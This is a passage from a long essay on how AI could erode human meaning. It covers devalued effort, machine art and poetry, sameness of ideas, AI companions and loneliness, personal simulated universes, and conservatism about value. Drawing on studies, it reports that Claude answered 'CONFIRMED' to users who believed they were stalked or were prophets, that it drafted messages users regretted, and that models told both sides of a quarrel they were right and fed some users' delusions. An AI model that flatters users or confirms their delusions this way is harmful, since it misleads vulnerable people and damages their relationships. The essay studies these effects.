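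Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire freelancers. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured applicants who tailored their letters to the job, because the effort predicted good work. Once AI could tailor a letter in seconds, tailored letters no longer predicted good work. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if letters gave employers no information, the most able fifth of workers would get 19% fewer jobs. When an applicant still spends an hour writing her own letter, that effort now means less to the employer.

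### How much depends on his theory of mind?

Bakker describes a second route to the same disaster, through science. Teachers once called some children lazy, but the word seems cruel once a child is diagnosed with a learning disability. In court, an offender whose brain abnormality weakens his self-control may seem less to blame, but he is also more likely to offend again, so he may stay in prison longer. Bakker expects such conflicts to become more common as science explains more behaviour, until nobody can use the idea of responsibility without contradiction.

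This part of Bakker's argument relies on what he calls the Blind Brain Theory. According to the theory, looking inward gives people almost no information about how their brains work, and they can't notice how much is missing. Bakker concludes that beliefs, reasons and meanings, as most philosophers understand them, don't exist. Critics object that he contradicts himself by giving people reasons to believe this. He replies that an atheist can use the word "God" without believing in God. That fairly answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. A critic can also agree with him that people are wholly part of nature and still reject his account of the mind, as *response to R. Scott Bakker on transcendental phenomenology and BBT* (2015) does.

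The argument about artificial speakers doesn't depend on the theory. Anyone who thinks affection is real can accept that people recognise it by cues, and that machines can produce those cues without the affection. This view arguably makes it easier to say what is wrong with counterfeit affection, since there is real affection to compare it with.

Without the theory, though, the collapse seems less clearly inevitable. Bakker argues that the shortcuts must fail because they depend on stable surroundings, which science never stops changing. But people can learn new shortcuts. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people could tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones only 50–52% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. Many relied on shortcuts, taking words like "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. *Is This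 Book AI-Generated?* (2026) contrasts this with later research by Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025), in which people who use AI for writing every day were very good at spotting AI-written non-fiction and could point to the phrases that gave it away. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

Those five read carefully because it was their task, unlike people scrolling through messages on a bus. They also relied on patterns in the writing of particular models. A superintelligence's writing would presumably have no such patterns unless its makers wanted it to.

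### Hoel and the worn-out original

*The semantic apocalypse* (Hoel, 2019) responds to poems by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet, the model continued clumsily for a few lines, then wrote "Thou hast not a thousand days to tell me thou art beautiful." The line moved Hoel, and he was horrified that it came from something that had never loved anyone or lived through a single day. He called such work a "deep fake" of meaning. When he listens to the music of Hildegard of Bingen, a medieval abbess who saw visions, he hears her longing. A machine could write more music in her style, but there would be no longing in it. He asks readers to imagine a website that shows a new and perfect Shakespeare sonnet each time they refresh it.

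In 2019 Hoel worried mainly that the imitations would be empty. In his March 2025 essay, *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, he worried more about what they would do to the originals. OpenAI had just released an image generator that could redraw any photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and such pictures were suddenly everywhere. Hoel loved the one he made of his children, but by his third picture he felt sad. He shows a crowd scene that took a Ghibli artist 15 months beside an imitation that took him 30 seconds to prompt. The imitation is worse, but he thinks it only has to be close to weaken the original's meaning. A word repeated enough times starts to sound like noise, an effect psychologists call semantic satiation, and he thinks a flood of near-copies does the same to art. His children choose *My Neighbor Totoro* every weekend, and he expected to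 feel further from it the next time, because it would "just be more Ghibli".

The evidence for this is Hoel's own reaction and some similar posts on social media. Semantic satiation usually wears off soon after the repetition stops, and the Ghibli craze was also short. Searches for the tool peaked within a week and had declined by early April (Design Observer, 2025). Nobody seems to have checked whether people enjoyed *Totoro* less afterwards.

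An older experiment suggests that the effect may depend on how good the art is. Aaron Meskin and colleagues (2013) showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise, and by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, but this didn't happen with Millais. If that holds generally, people should tire of imitations of *Totoro* sooner than of *Totoro* itself. But the students saw the same paintings repeatedly rather than thousands of imitations, so Hoel's claim remains untested.

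### After the camera and the phonograph

People have made similar complaints before. The poet Charles Baudelaire called photography art's mortal enemy in 1859. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that recorded music would end amateur playing, and asked whether machines would soon put babies to sleep. He was partly right about amateur playing. American factories made about 364,000 pianos in 1909 and have never made as many since, although cars and radio also gave families other things to do.

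Scott Alexander's *The Colors of Her Coat* answers Hoel with earlier cases of technology making rare experiences common. In medieval Europe, the best blue paint came from a stone mined in Afghanistan, and painters saved it for the Virgin Mary's robe. A peasant might see that blue only in church. Factories later made it cheaply, and in the 1960s the artist Yves Klein covered whole canvases with it, which many gallery visitors walk past. Similarly, the phonograph soon let people hear the tenor Enrico Caruso twenty times a day without leaving the house.

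Alexander accepts that people lose something through these changes, though he wouldn't want to undo them. He thinks an individual can still resist the loss by staying attentive, as a small child does when a parent reads the same book for the thousandth time. But he grants that this doesn't solve the problem for a whole society, because many people won't manage it.

An original can keep its appeal even when copies are cheap. Anyone can hear Taylor Swift's songs for almost nothing, yet people spent about $2 billion on tickets for her 2023–24 tour. The recordings may well have helped ticket sales, because they gave millions of people a reason to want to see her in person.

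That example also shows what is new about AI. The phonograph could only reproduce what a real person had sung, and Caruso's records made him rich and famous. Generative AI produces new works in an artist's style, and they have no performer whom people can buy a ticket to see.

When the camera took over much of the market for accurate portraits, some painters turned to Impressionism and Cubism, which cameras couldn't do. Alexander suggests that cheap images and music helped make Studio Ghibli possible, but doubts that this pattern must continue. He asks why anything would stay rare if AI were better than every human artist and ran in 100,000 copies at ten times human speed. Such machines could adopt a new style the week after someone invented it.

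### Can people tell, and do they care?

Readers struggled to identify machine poetry well before ChatGPT. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people mistook 54% of the AI poems for human work and 49% of the human poems for AI.

Brian Porter and Édouard Machery (2024) ran the best-known test since then. They gave 230 people ten poems, five by poets including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot and five that ChatGPT had written in the style of other poets. Readers identified the source correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the machine's poems higher for quality, at an average of 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18 for the human ones. Few of these readers were experts, and an easy imitation is probably more enjoyable on a first reading than a poem by Chaucer. But the 50 humanities students and graduates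 in *Creating a digital poet* (2026) did little better, judging the human poems to be human 54% of the time and the machine's poems to be human 52% of the time.

Readers do care who wrote a poem. Porter and Machery showed the poems to another 466 readers and said who had supposedly written them. Those who thought they were reading named poets rated the same poems 0.81 points higher than those who thought they were reading AI. Respect for famous names may explain some of that difference. The difference is also smaller than the 1.12-point lead that the AI poems had among readers who knew nothing about who wrote them, so an honest label might have reduced that lead without eliminating it.

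Most art has no reliable label showing whether a human or AI made it, so people decide for themselves. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied these judgments using a test that Alexander had given his readers in 2024. More than 11,000 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, and the median score was 60%. They also named a favourite, which they believed was human-made 77% of the time, while others believed this of the same pictures only 55% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures, including the 26 made by AI.

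Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed that a person had made it. This low-opinion group was slightly more accurate overall than the people who liked AI art best, so carelessness doesn't explain the mistake.

Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people enjoy a picture more because they believe a human made it, or whether they feel moved and conclude that somebody must have meant to move them. Poetry readers also gave higher ratings to poems they thought were written by humans. They rated each poem before guessing its author, but they may already have suspected the answer. If people do infer a human author from their feelings, they are using one of Bakker's shortcuts, and it leads them to the wrong answer when a machine made the work. Alexander's test wasn't typical of what people see online, because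 his readers are unusually interested in AI and he had removed pictures with obvious faults. But image generators have improved a good deal since 2024.

Hoel guessed in 2019 that a "certified human" sticker wouldn't matter much for art, because people read poems for the writing itself, whereas they watch chess for the contest. The label experiments suggest he was too pessimistic. They also suggest that respect for human work won't be enough to protect it, since people readily credit machine-made work to a human who doesn't exist.

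### More of the same

Large amounts of machine-made work would do less harm to human work if they were varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them see ideas from GPT-4 first. Judges rated stories by writers who could see up to five ideas as 8% more novel than stories by writers who had no help. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another, so readers as a group got less variety.

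AI can also push writers towards one culture. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some of them with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions made the Indians' essays more like the Americans'. The AI tended to suggest pizza and Christmas, and someone who typed "S" for the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan might get Shaquille O'Neal. Indians accepted more suggestions than Americans did (25% against 19%) but had to correct them more often, so the AI helped them less. These were short tasks in English, and a writer with more time or a stronger reason to care might have ignored the suggestions.

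Switching to another company's model may not make the answers much more varied. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. People often call time a river too, but when Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) gave people and a range of models the same creativity tests, the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

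The sameness may be spreading to people who aren't using AI at the time. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of recorded talks and podcasts, and found that speakers used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with AI's help. The change is an early sign that machines can influence which variants people pass on, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted for culture in general, though saying "delve" more often is harmless and people have always picked up words from what they read.

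None of this has to be permanent. Companies could train models to give more varied answers, and users can ask for more unusual ones. Go players became more inventive after AlphaGo, and Baillie Gifford's *AI isn’t coming for your job, it’s coming for your mind* (2026) presents this as an example of AI adding new ideas to human culture. But Go has a clear winner, so players could tell which of the new moves were good. Writers have no such test, and the safest suggestion to accept is usually a conventional one.

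### Would human work become more precious?

One reader answered Hoel by comparing art to food. American fast food horrified European gourmets after the war and spread anyway. Then a generation that had grown up on it looked for old recipes and asked their grandmothers how to cook them. Cheap burgers are still everywhere, but so is good regional cooking, and the reader thinks a similar mix is the best anyone can hope for in art.

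In experiments by Blaine Horton and colleagues (2023), people rated a picture with a human label as more creative when they compared it with one labelled as AI-made. This suggests that abundant machine art could raise the standing of human art, at least among people who know which is which.

Even if human-made art has higher standing, artists may not be able to make a living from it. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for stock images after it began to accept AI-made ones. The number of images for sale rose sharply, and the number of artists selling work made without AI fell. Someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure has no reason to care who drew it. People who want a portrait of their daughter may care a great deal, but there are far fewer of them, and many illustrators learned their craft by making simple commercial pictures.

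The comparison with food also assumes that people can tell the difference. A diner can taste a good stew and perhaps watch the cook make it. The readers who preferred ChatGPT to Dickinson would need someone trustworthy to tell them which was which, and a dishonest seller would have a reason to lie.

Artists could respond by making work whose value depends on its being true. Hoel thought in 2019 that novelists were already doing this by writing fiction drawn closely from their own lives. His example is Joan Didion, who reported in the 1960s that someone at a hippie commune had found a "double death" symbol in her name. Decades later her husband died, and then her daughter. The prophecy is chilling because it came true for her, whereas in an invented story it would be contrived. An AI could invent a life with a better coincidence, but readers would stop caring once they learned it was invented.

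People rarely have this problem with those they know. A grandmother doesn't judge her granddaughter's clumsy birthday poem, or the scarf the girl knitted, against what a machine can make. If the girl had an AI write the poem, her grandmother might be just as pleased, as long as she didn't know. But once she knows that any child can use AI to produce a charming poem in seconds, she may begin to wonder whether the girl wrote even the poems that are her own.

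## Could people stop sharing a common world?

The grandmother and the girl who gave her the poem still talk to each other, but AI could give people fewer reasons to talk, or less in common when they do. It might meet people's needs so well that they stop relying on one another, advise each person privately on what to believe, or eventually give each person their own simulated world. Any of these could cause fragmentation, in which a shared world of meaning breaks up into private ones.

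### Needing other people less

A woman who moves to a new town usually gets to know people by needing their help. She borrows a ladder from next door, asks another parent about the school, and finds someone to feed the cat. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a talk, predicts that advanced AI will erode this kind of dependence, though it calls this story speculative. It expects the largest effects to come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", and rejects the picture of AI as an alien species that threatens human survival.

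People could stop sharing a common world even if the machines work as intended. Suppose an AI assistant gives a newcomer better advice about schools than her neighbours could, and a robot brings her a ladder and feeds her cat. She is better off each time, but her neighbours never learn her name. They may lose something too, since some of them would have liked to be asked for help.

Some young people already avoid asking others for support. The Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection, surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a report in March 2026. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* describes one group who had plenty of friends but took their troubles to AI because they felt they couldn't bring them to anyone. A 24-year-old man went back to using it when he realised that "people got tired of me complaining about the same thing". Listening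 to repeated complaints is part of being a friend, and though his friends may be relieved, they may also hesitate to call him when they need support. Most respondents weren't like him, and 53% said they set clear boundaries and used AI alongside human support.

Depending on other people can also be terrible. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2006 that when American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, domestic violence fell by about 30% and fewer women killed themselves. A machine that made teenagers less dependent on their parents could do similar good for those with cruel parents, but unfortunately it would also make those with kind parents less dependent.

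### Do AI companions make people lonelier?

AI companions seem to reduce loneliness in the short term. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic* describes experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. In one, about 600 people spent 15 minutes talking to a companion app or a person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 20 percentage points with the app and 19 with the person, and didn't fall in the other groups. Over ten years, though, an app may not do as well as a friend.

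Longer trials have found less benefit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely on average, but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

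People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because he was lonely. The researchers did assign voice or text and the type of conversation, but these made little difference. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same time chatting, though this advantage faded with heavy use, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier. The average participant also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, far less time than people would spend with an artificial friend.

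*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included the comparison that this trial lacked. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. The study found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships more, but this is also a correlation.

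A much larger survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covers people in 16 countries who chose to use AI companions (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). It involved 15,925 interviews with people aged 15 to 22 between 28 May and 21 August, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend.

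Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that these young people were lonelier than the rest, with about 70% higher odds of high loneliness after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Odds exaggerate the difference a little. If 25% of the others were very lonely, for example, 70% higher odds would mean that about 36% of the companion users were. The researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. They also used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries.

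In the Rithm survey, 21% of young people from low-income households felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% from high-income ones, yet the low-income group was three times less likely than others to engage with AI. These results complicate the simplest explanation, that lonely people turn to machines.

AI doesn't seem to have replaced many friends so far. In Gallup's median country, 93% of young people had a close friend they mostly saw in person, and only 4% had digital friendships but no such friend. Only a minority of users rated their experience with AI companions as high quality, ranging from 12% in Poland to 45% in Australia. ScienceAlert's *Almost 75% of American Teens Have Used AI Companions, Study Finds* describes a 2025 survey in which American teenagers gave similar answers. A third of those who used AI companions had discussed something serious with one instead of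 with a person, but 80% spent more time with real friends than with the AI.

The studies therefore give little reason to think that AI companions cause much loneliness at present. They are less useful for predicting the effects of a superintelligent companion that is always available and interesting. People might prefer such a companion to their friends without feeling lonely.

### Why company might not be enough

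The philosopher Hannah Arendt gave a reason to think people could lose a common world even if nobody felt lonely. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she compares the world people share to a table that both connects and separates those sitting around it. By "world" she means what people make and keep in common, such as buildings, laws, works of art and public affairs. She then imagines a séance at which the table suddenly vanishes, leaving people sitting opposite one another with nothing to connect them.

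Arendt also thought that people know something is real because others see it from different positions. Suppose three people use the same bridge. An engineer notices the rust, a cyclist hates the kerb, and a widow remembers that her husband helped to build it. Each can learn about the bridge from the others, and the widow can object if the council proposes to demolish it. If each had a perfect bridge of their own, they would have nothing to argue about, and the widow could not talk about her husband with anyone else who used the bridge he helped to build.

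In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari ties meaning to shared belief. He argues that fasting during Ramadan or voting in an election seems meaningful to someone because their parents, neighbours and many strangers think so too. Money and nations depend on shared belief in the same way. The dollar keeps its value if one person stops believing in it, but would lose it if everyone did. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari suggests that future computer networks may resemble a cocoon more than a web, though he is thinking largely of rival blocs such as China and the United States.

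This account fits shared practices like Ramadan better than private ones like growing roses. On Harry Frankfurt's view, a man's love of growing roses is enough to make it meaningful, even if his neighbours don't think roses matter. Susan Wolf would add that some things, such as pulling a child out of a lake, are worth doing whatever people believe. So fragmentation wouldn't remove all meaning, but it would do most damage to things that exist only between people, like vows, honours, public office and worship. For example, a Crow warrior could have gone on planting his stick by himself, but he wouldn't have been counting coup without others who recognised the act.

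### Taking every question to a private adviser

People already discuss some of these shared matters with machines. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed American adults who use AI companions and found that 31% had explored major family issues (such as whether to have children) with their bot, 26% had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 11% had explored how to vote. It also found that more than a third said the bot agreed with them too much, and that most expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness.

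An AI adviser may hear only from the wife in a marriage while another copy of it hears only from the husband, whereas a friend of the couple knows both people.

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the transcripts and rate whether each conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or make decisions for the user that should express the user's own values. For example, a man might ask whether his girlfriend was manipulating him, accept Claude's answer, and send her a message that Claude had written.

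Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

In these conversations, Claude usually agreed too strongly with something the user already suspected, and seldom invented falsehoods. It answered "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and to people who thought they were prophets. The most common subject of possible distortion was what someone else was thinking or feeling. Because that person wasn't there to object, two people who remembered the same quarrel could each come away with a different version of it and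 what looked like independent support.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of those users still held the beliefs. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that it misled them.

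Conversations with moderate or severe risks received a higher share of positive ratings from users than conversations in general. The risks also became more common in a separate set of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

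The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow anyone over time. The AI's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when the scale has only four levels. Friends also tell people that their exes are narcissists, and the study doesn't compare the chatbot's advice with advice from humans.

### Delusions with company

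A delusion is an extreme case of a private world, because the person holding it is sure of something nobody else can see. Other people's disbelief doesn't cure delusions, but it may lead someone to get help. Psychiatrists worry that a chatbot could take the place of those people and agree with the delusion.

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London examined 17 cases from news reports in 2025. The people had come to believe, for example, that they had a spiritual mission, or that the chatbot was conscious, was divine or loved them. Such reports can show how a delusion develops in conversation, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. Many of them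 would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, since psychosis and mania were common long before chatbots.

Medical records provide a somewhat better check. Søren Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned about the danger in 2023. He and his colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, often by worsening delusions. The number is small, but doctors may not have asked most patients about chatbots. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people in a manic state tend to talk a lot and chatbots are available at any hour.

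The evidence is good enough to say that chatbots can feed some people's delusions, but not that they make many healthy people delusional. Companies also have strong reasons to train chatbots not to feed delusions.

### Losing the ability to judge

A perfectly truthful adviser could still do harm. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook argues that the slow decline of human autonomy is an underrated existential risk. He expects that as AI becomes better than people at making decisions, creating things and caring for others, relying on human judgement will eventually stop making sense, and people will lose these abilities through lack of practice. He is more worried about people becoming like machines than about AI becoming humanlike.

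Sharma and colleagues worry less about lost skills, pointing out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. They think a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Most of Krook's examples meet this condition. Although a woman who can't find north without a phone can still decide where to go, one who can't decide what she owes her sister has lost some of her ability to judge by her own values, and being told the answer won't replace it.

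Such a person would also have less to bring to Arendt's table. We ask the widow about the bridge because she sees it differently from the engineer. If each of them passed on an assistant's opinion, they would learn nothing from each other that they couldn't have learned by asking an assistant themselves.

The weakest part of Krook's prediction is his claim that the decline would be irrevocable. Children learn these skills from scratch, so one generation's laziness needn't carry over to the next. But they need adults to learn from, and if the adults had forgotten the skills, the decline could become very hard to reverse.

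### A universe for each person

An adviser leaves people in the same physical world. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, suggests giving each of them a separate one. He offers this as a solution to a problem in AI safety. If a superintelligence is to serve all of humanity, it has to combine everyone's values, and there may be no acceptable way to do so. Suppose three residents rank what they would like in their town square:

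| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Church | Park | Market |
| Ben | Park | Market | Church |
| Cara | Market | Church | Park |

Suppose a town will build a church, a park or a market. Ana and Cara prefer the church to the park, Ana and Ben prefer the park to the market, and Ben and Cara prefer the market to the church. Whichever the town builds, two of the three would rather have something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

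Yampolskiy would build all three squares, each in its own simulated universe, which a superintelligence would adjust to the owner's wishes. The owner could be a king, a slave or the hero of a difficult adventure. Robots would look after people's bodies, or people would live on as software. In the complete simulated universe he describes, the other characters are not conscious. He makes the large assumption that AI can already learn what each person values, but he thinks his plan avoids the harder problem of reconciling those values. He concludes that "virtually everyone can be happy" in a personal universe.

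Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose similar virtual worlds to reduce i-risk, the danger that people lose their reason to live. They call the goal "unconditional basic meaning", by analogy with a basic income. Doctors who had lost their jobs could treat simulated patients, teachers could teach simulated pupils, and animal lovers could look after creatures cuter than any they had seen. An AI would choose suitable activities for each person, monitor how they felt, and praise them for how they were doing. Ziesche and Yampolskiy answer people who find this unattractive by saying that collecting virtual objects is not significantly different from collecting stamps.

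They are probably right about stamps, but treating patients is different. Ziesche and Yampolskiy cite a questionnaire that measures *ikigai* with nine statements, three of which concern other people: having an impact on someone, contributing to someone or to society, and being needed. A doctor with simulated patients might agree with all three. But if the patients feel nothing, she isn't helping anyone. If they do feel something, they are "moral patients", as Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out, and nobody may harm them, so it would be cruel to make them ill just to give her someone to cure. The paper opens with a passage that illustrates this difficulty well, from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. In it, a man stages his comic operas "with puppet performers and audience".

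Critics can therefore describe the success of Yampolskiy's plan as the catastrophe. Every inhabitant would be safe, busy and satisfied, but there would be no common world left. He would let people visit one another's universes, and two people could live in the same one if they accepted a common set of values, with a "divorce" option. But he treats sharing as a loss, noting that a shared universe would suit each of them less well. This overlooks how many people want to share a world with others. Ana may want a congregation with Ben in it, and neither a church building nor a simulation of Ben would give her that.

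This separation would be hard to reverse. Yampolskiy suggests that technology should make people "forget" that their universe is simulated, to spare them the distress of thinking that nothing outside themselves is real. People who had forgotten that anywhere else existed could not decide to leave. He accepts that researchers should study how living in a "fake" world would affect people, and he considers letting people watch recordings of themselves from outside the simulation, which would give them a chance to object.

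Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would see little wrong with people living in separate worlds, and a follower of Frankfurt could find such lives full of meaning. Even people who value a common world might accept separate ones in some cases. Members of a persecuted minority, for example, have often had good reason to wish for a world without their neighbours, and they could share one with each other. The most objectionable version is a world with a single real inhabitant who doesn't know they are the only one.

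### More alike and further apart

However, other research suggests that AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike. If a few models advise billions of people, those people might end up with too much in common.

But people can sound alike without seeing things the same way. Suppose a couple have a fight, and each asks the same assistant who was right. It tells both of them, in much the same words, that their feelings are valid and their partner is being unfair. They now talk more alike but agree less. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested models on moral conflicts, describing each conflict once from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides they were not in the wrong.

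Arendt thought a common world could end through fragmentation, as when a tyranny isolates people from one another, or through homogenisation, as when everyone in a mass society repeats what their neighbours think. In both cases people stop seeing the same thing from different positions, which she thought was what made the world common. So the two can happen together, and each can make the other harder to notice.

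Which effect will be stronger probably depends on how companies design their systems. Present models may give everyone similar answers partly because they know little about the person asking. An assistant with years of memories of one user could fit its answers to that user much more closely. The activist Eli Pariser made a similar prediction about the internet in 2011, warning that personalised search and news would seal everyone inside a "filter bubble". But a 2022 evidence review by Oxford's Reuters Institute found that such isolation was much rarer than people assumed, with studies putting about 6–8% of the British public in partisan online news echo chambers. Most people got their news from a few large outlets that everybody used. This finding is less reassuring about AI, because a search engine can only choose among articles that exist, while an AI can write a new one for each reader.

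### Machines that help people agree

AI can also bring people closer together if its makers design it to. In a talk described by the Columbia Data Science Institute, the economist Glen Weyl urged his audience to stop thinking of AI as a rival to humanity and to build systems that help people and societies think together.

Several experiments suggest that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4, which was told to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The same kind of system can therefore encourage one person's theory about being stalked or talk another person out of a theory about the moon landings, depending on what its makers ask it to do.

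People can share a world without agreeing about it, and AI may help them do that too. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired supporters and opponents of gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, an AI suggested more considerate ways for one person to rephrase their messages. The other person felt better understood, and both sides kept their opinions about guns.

The most ambitious test used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) put British participants into small groups and asked each person to write down their views on public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted a statement that the whole group might support, then revised it in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time,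 and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also gave weight to minority views.

These are modest gains from short sessions, and nobody knows whether they would last in a bitter national dispute. The machine also didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. The participants never spoke to one another, but only wrote to the machine and read what it wrote back. A society that settled all its disagreements this way might lose the habit of arguing in person. The participants did at least have a question in common, because Parliament sets one voting age for general elections across the country.

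## What would count as preventing it?

Those participants could also take for granted that women vote. In 1908 the novelist Mary Ward helped found a national league of British women who opposed women's suffrage because they thought governing the country was men's work and women had work of their own. Many members had built their lives on that division of work, which has since largely disappeared. Hardly anyone in Britain thinks its loss was a catastrophe.

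Every generation loses some of the roles and beliefs that gave its parents' lives meaning, and some of those losses are for the better. Preventing a catastrophe therefore can't mean preventing every loss. People would need some way to distinguish a catastrophic loss from an ordinary one, preferably before it was complete.

### Changes that correct a mistake

Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, suggests judging a change by how people got from the old view to the new one. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing keeps moving unless something pushes it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball flies on after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's physics explained both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians had got stuck. Nobody could show in a similar way that going back to Aristotle would resolve Galileo's difficulties.

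Taylor thinks some moral changes are improvements in the same way. He imagines a boy called Pete who screams at his parents because he vaguely feels that they owe him more as the eldest. Once Pete notices this belief, he rejects it, since he would never have accepted it as a principle. He has good reason to think he has improved because he has cleared up a confusion. On a larger scale, opponents of women's rights increasingly had to argue that women deserved equality in principle but were unfortunately too weak or less able, and these excuses failed when women got the chance to try.

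The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a related way to settle conflicts, in which people who are torn between two values find a more comprehensive one that includes both. In 1922 Mordecai Kaplan, a New York rabbi, had his 12-year-old daughter Judith read from scripture before the congregation, in what historians usually call the first American bat mitzvah. A congregation torn between tradition and fairness could decide that it cared about both because it wanted every child to take up the tradition. (Some AI researchers record judgments like this in "moral graphs".)

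Villagers correct a mistake when they give up a ceremony because they learn that the story behind it is false, but not when they give it up because a machine offers something easier to enjoy, even if that makes them happier.

This test is weak because almost anyone can describe a change of mind as an escape from error. People who join a religion often say they used to be blind, and so do people who leave one. A superintelligence could presumably write a convincing story of this kind about any change it wanted. Taylor also accepts that real improvements involve losses. He thinks people have almost certainly lost some of the goods of more closed ways of life in the move towards equal respect for everyone.

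### Keeping things because they exist

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a socialist, and he is not writing about party politics. He gives the example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one (quoted in Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). Cohen thinks this person treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. He admits that conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

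If an AI designed a festival that people would enjoy slightly more than the one their town had held for 300 years, Cohen would see a reason to keep the old one. The bias has limits, though. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, puts it roughly as follows. Let V(x) be the value of the existing thing, V(y) the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. People should make the replacement only if

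V(y) − V(x) > Δ(x)

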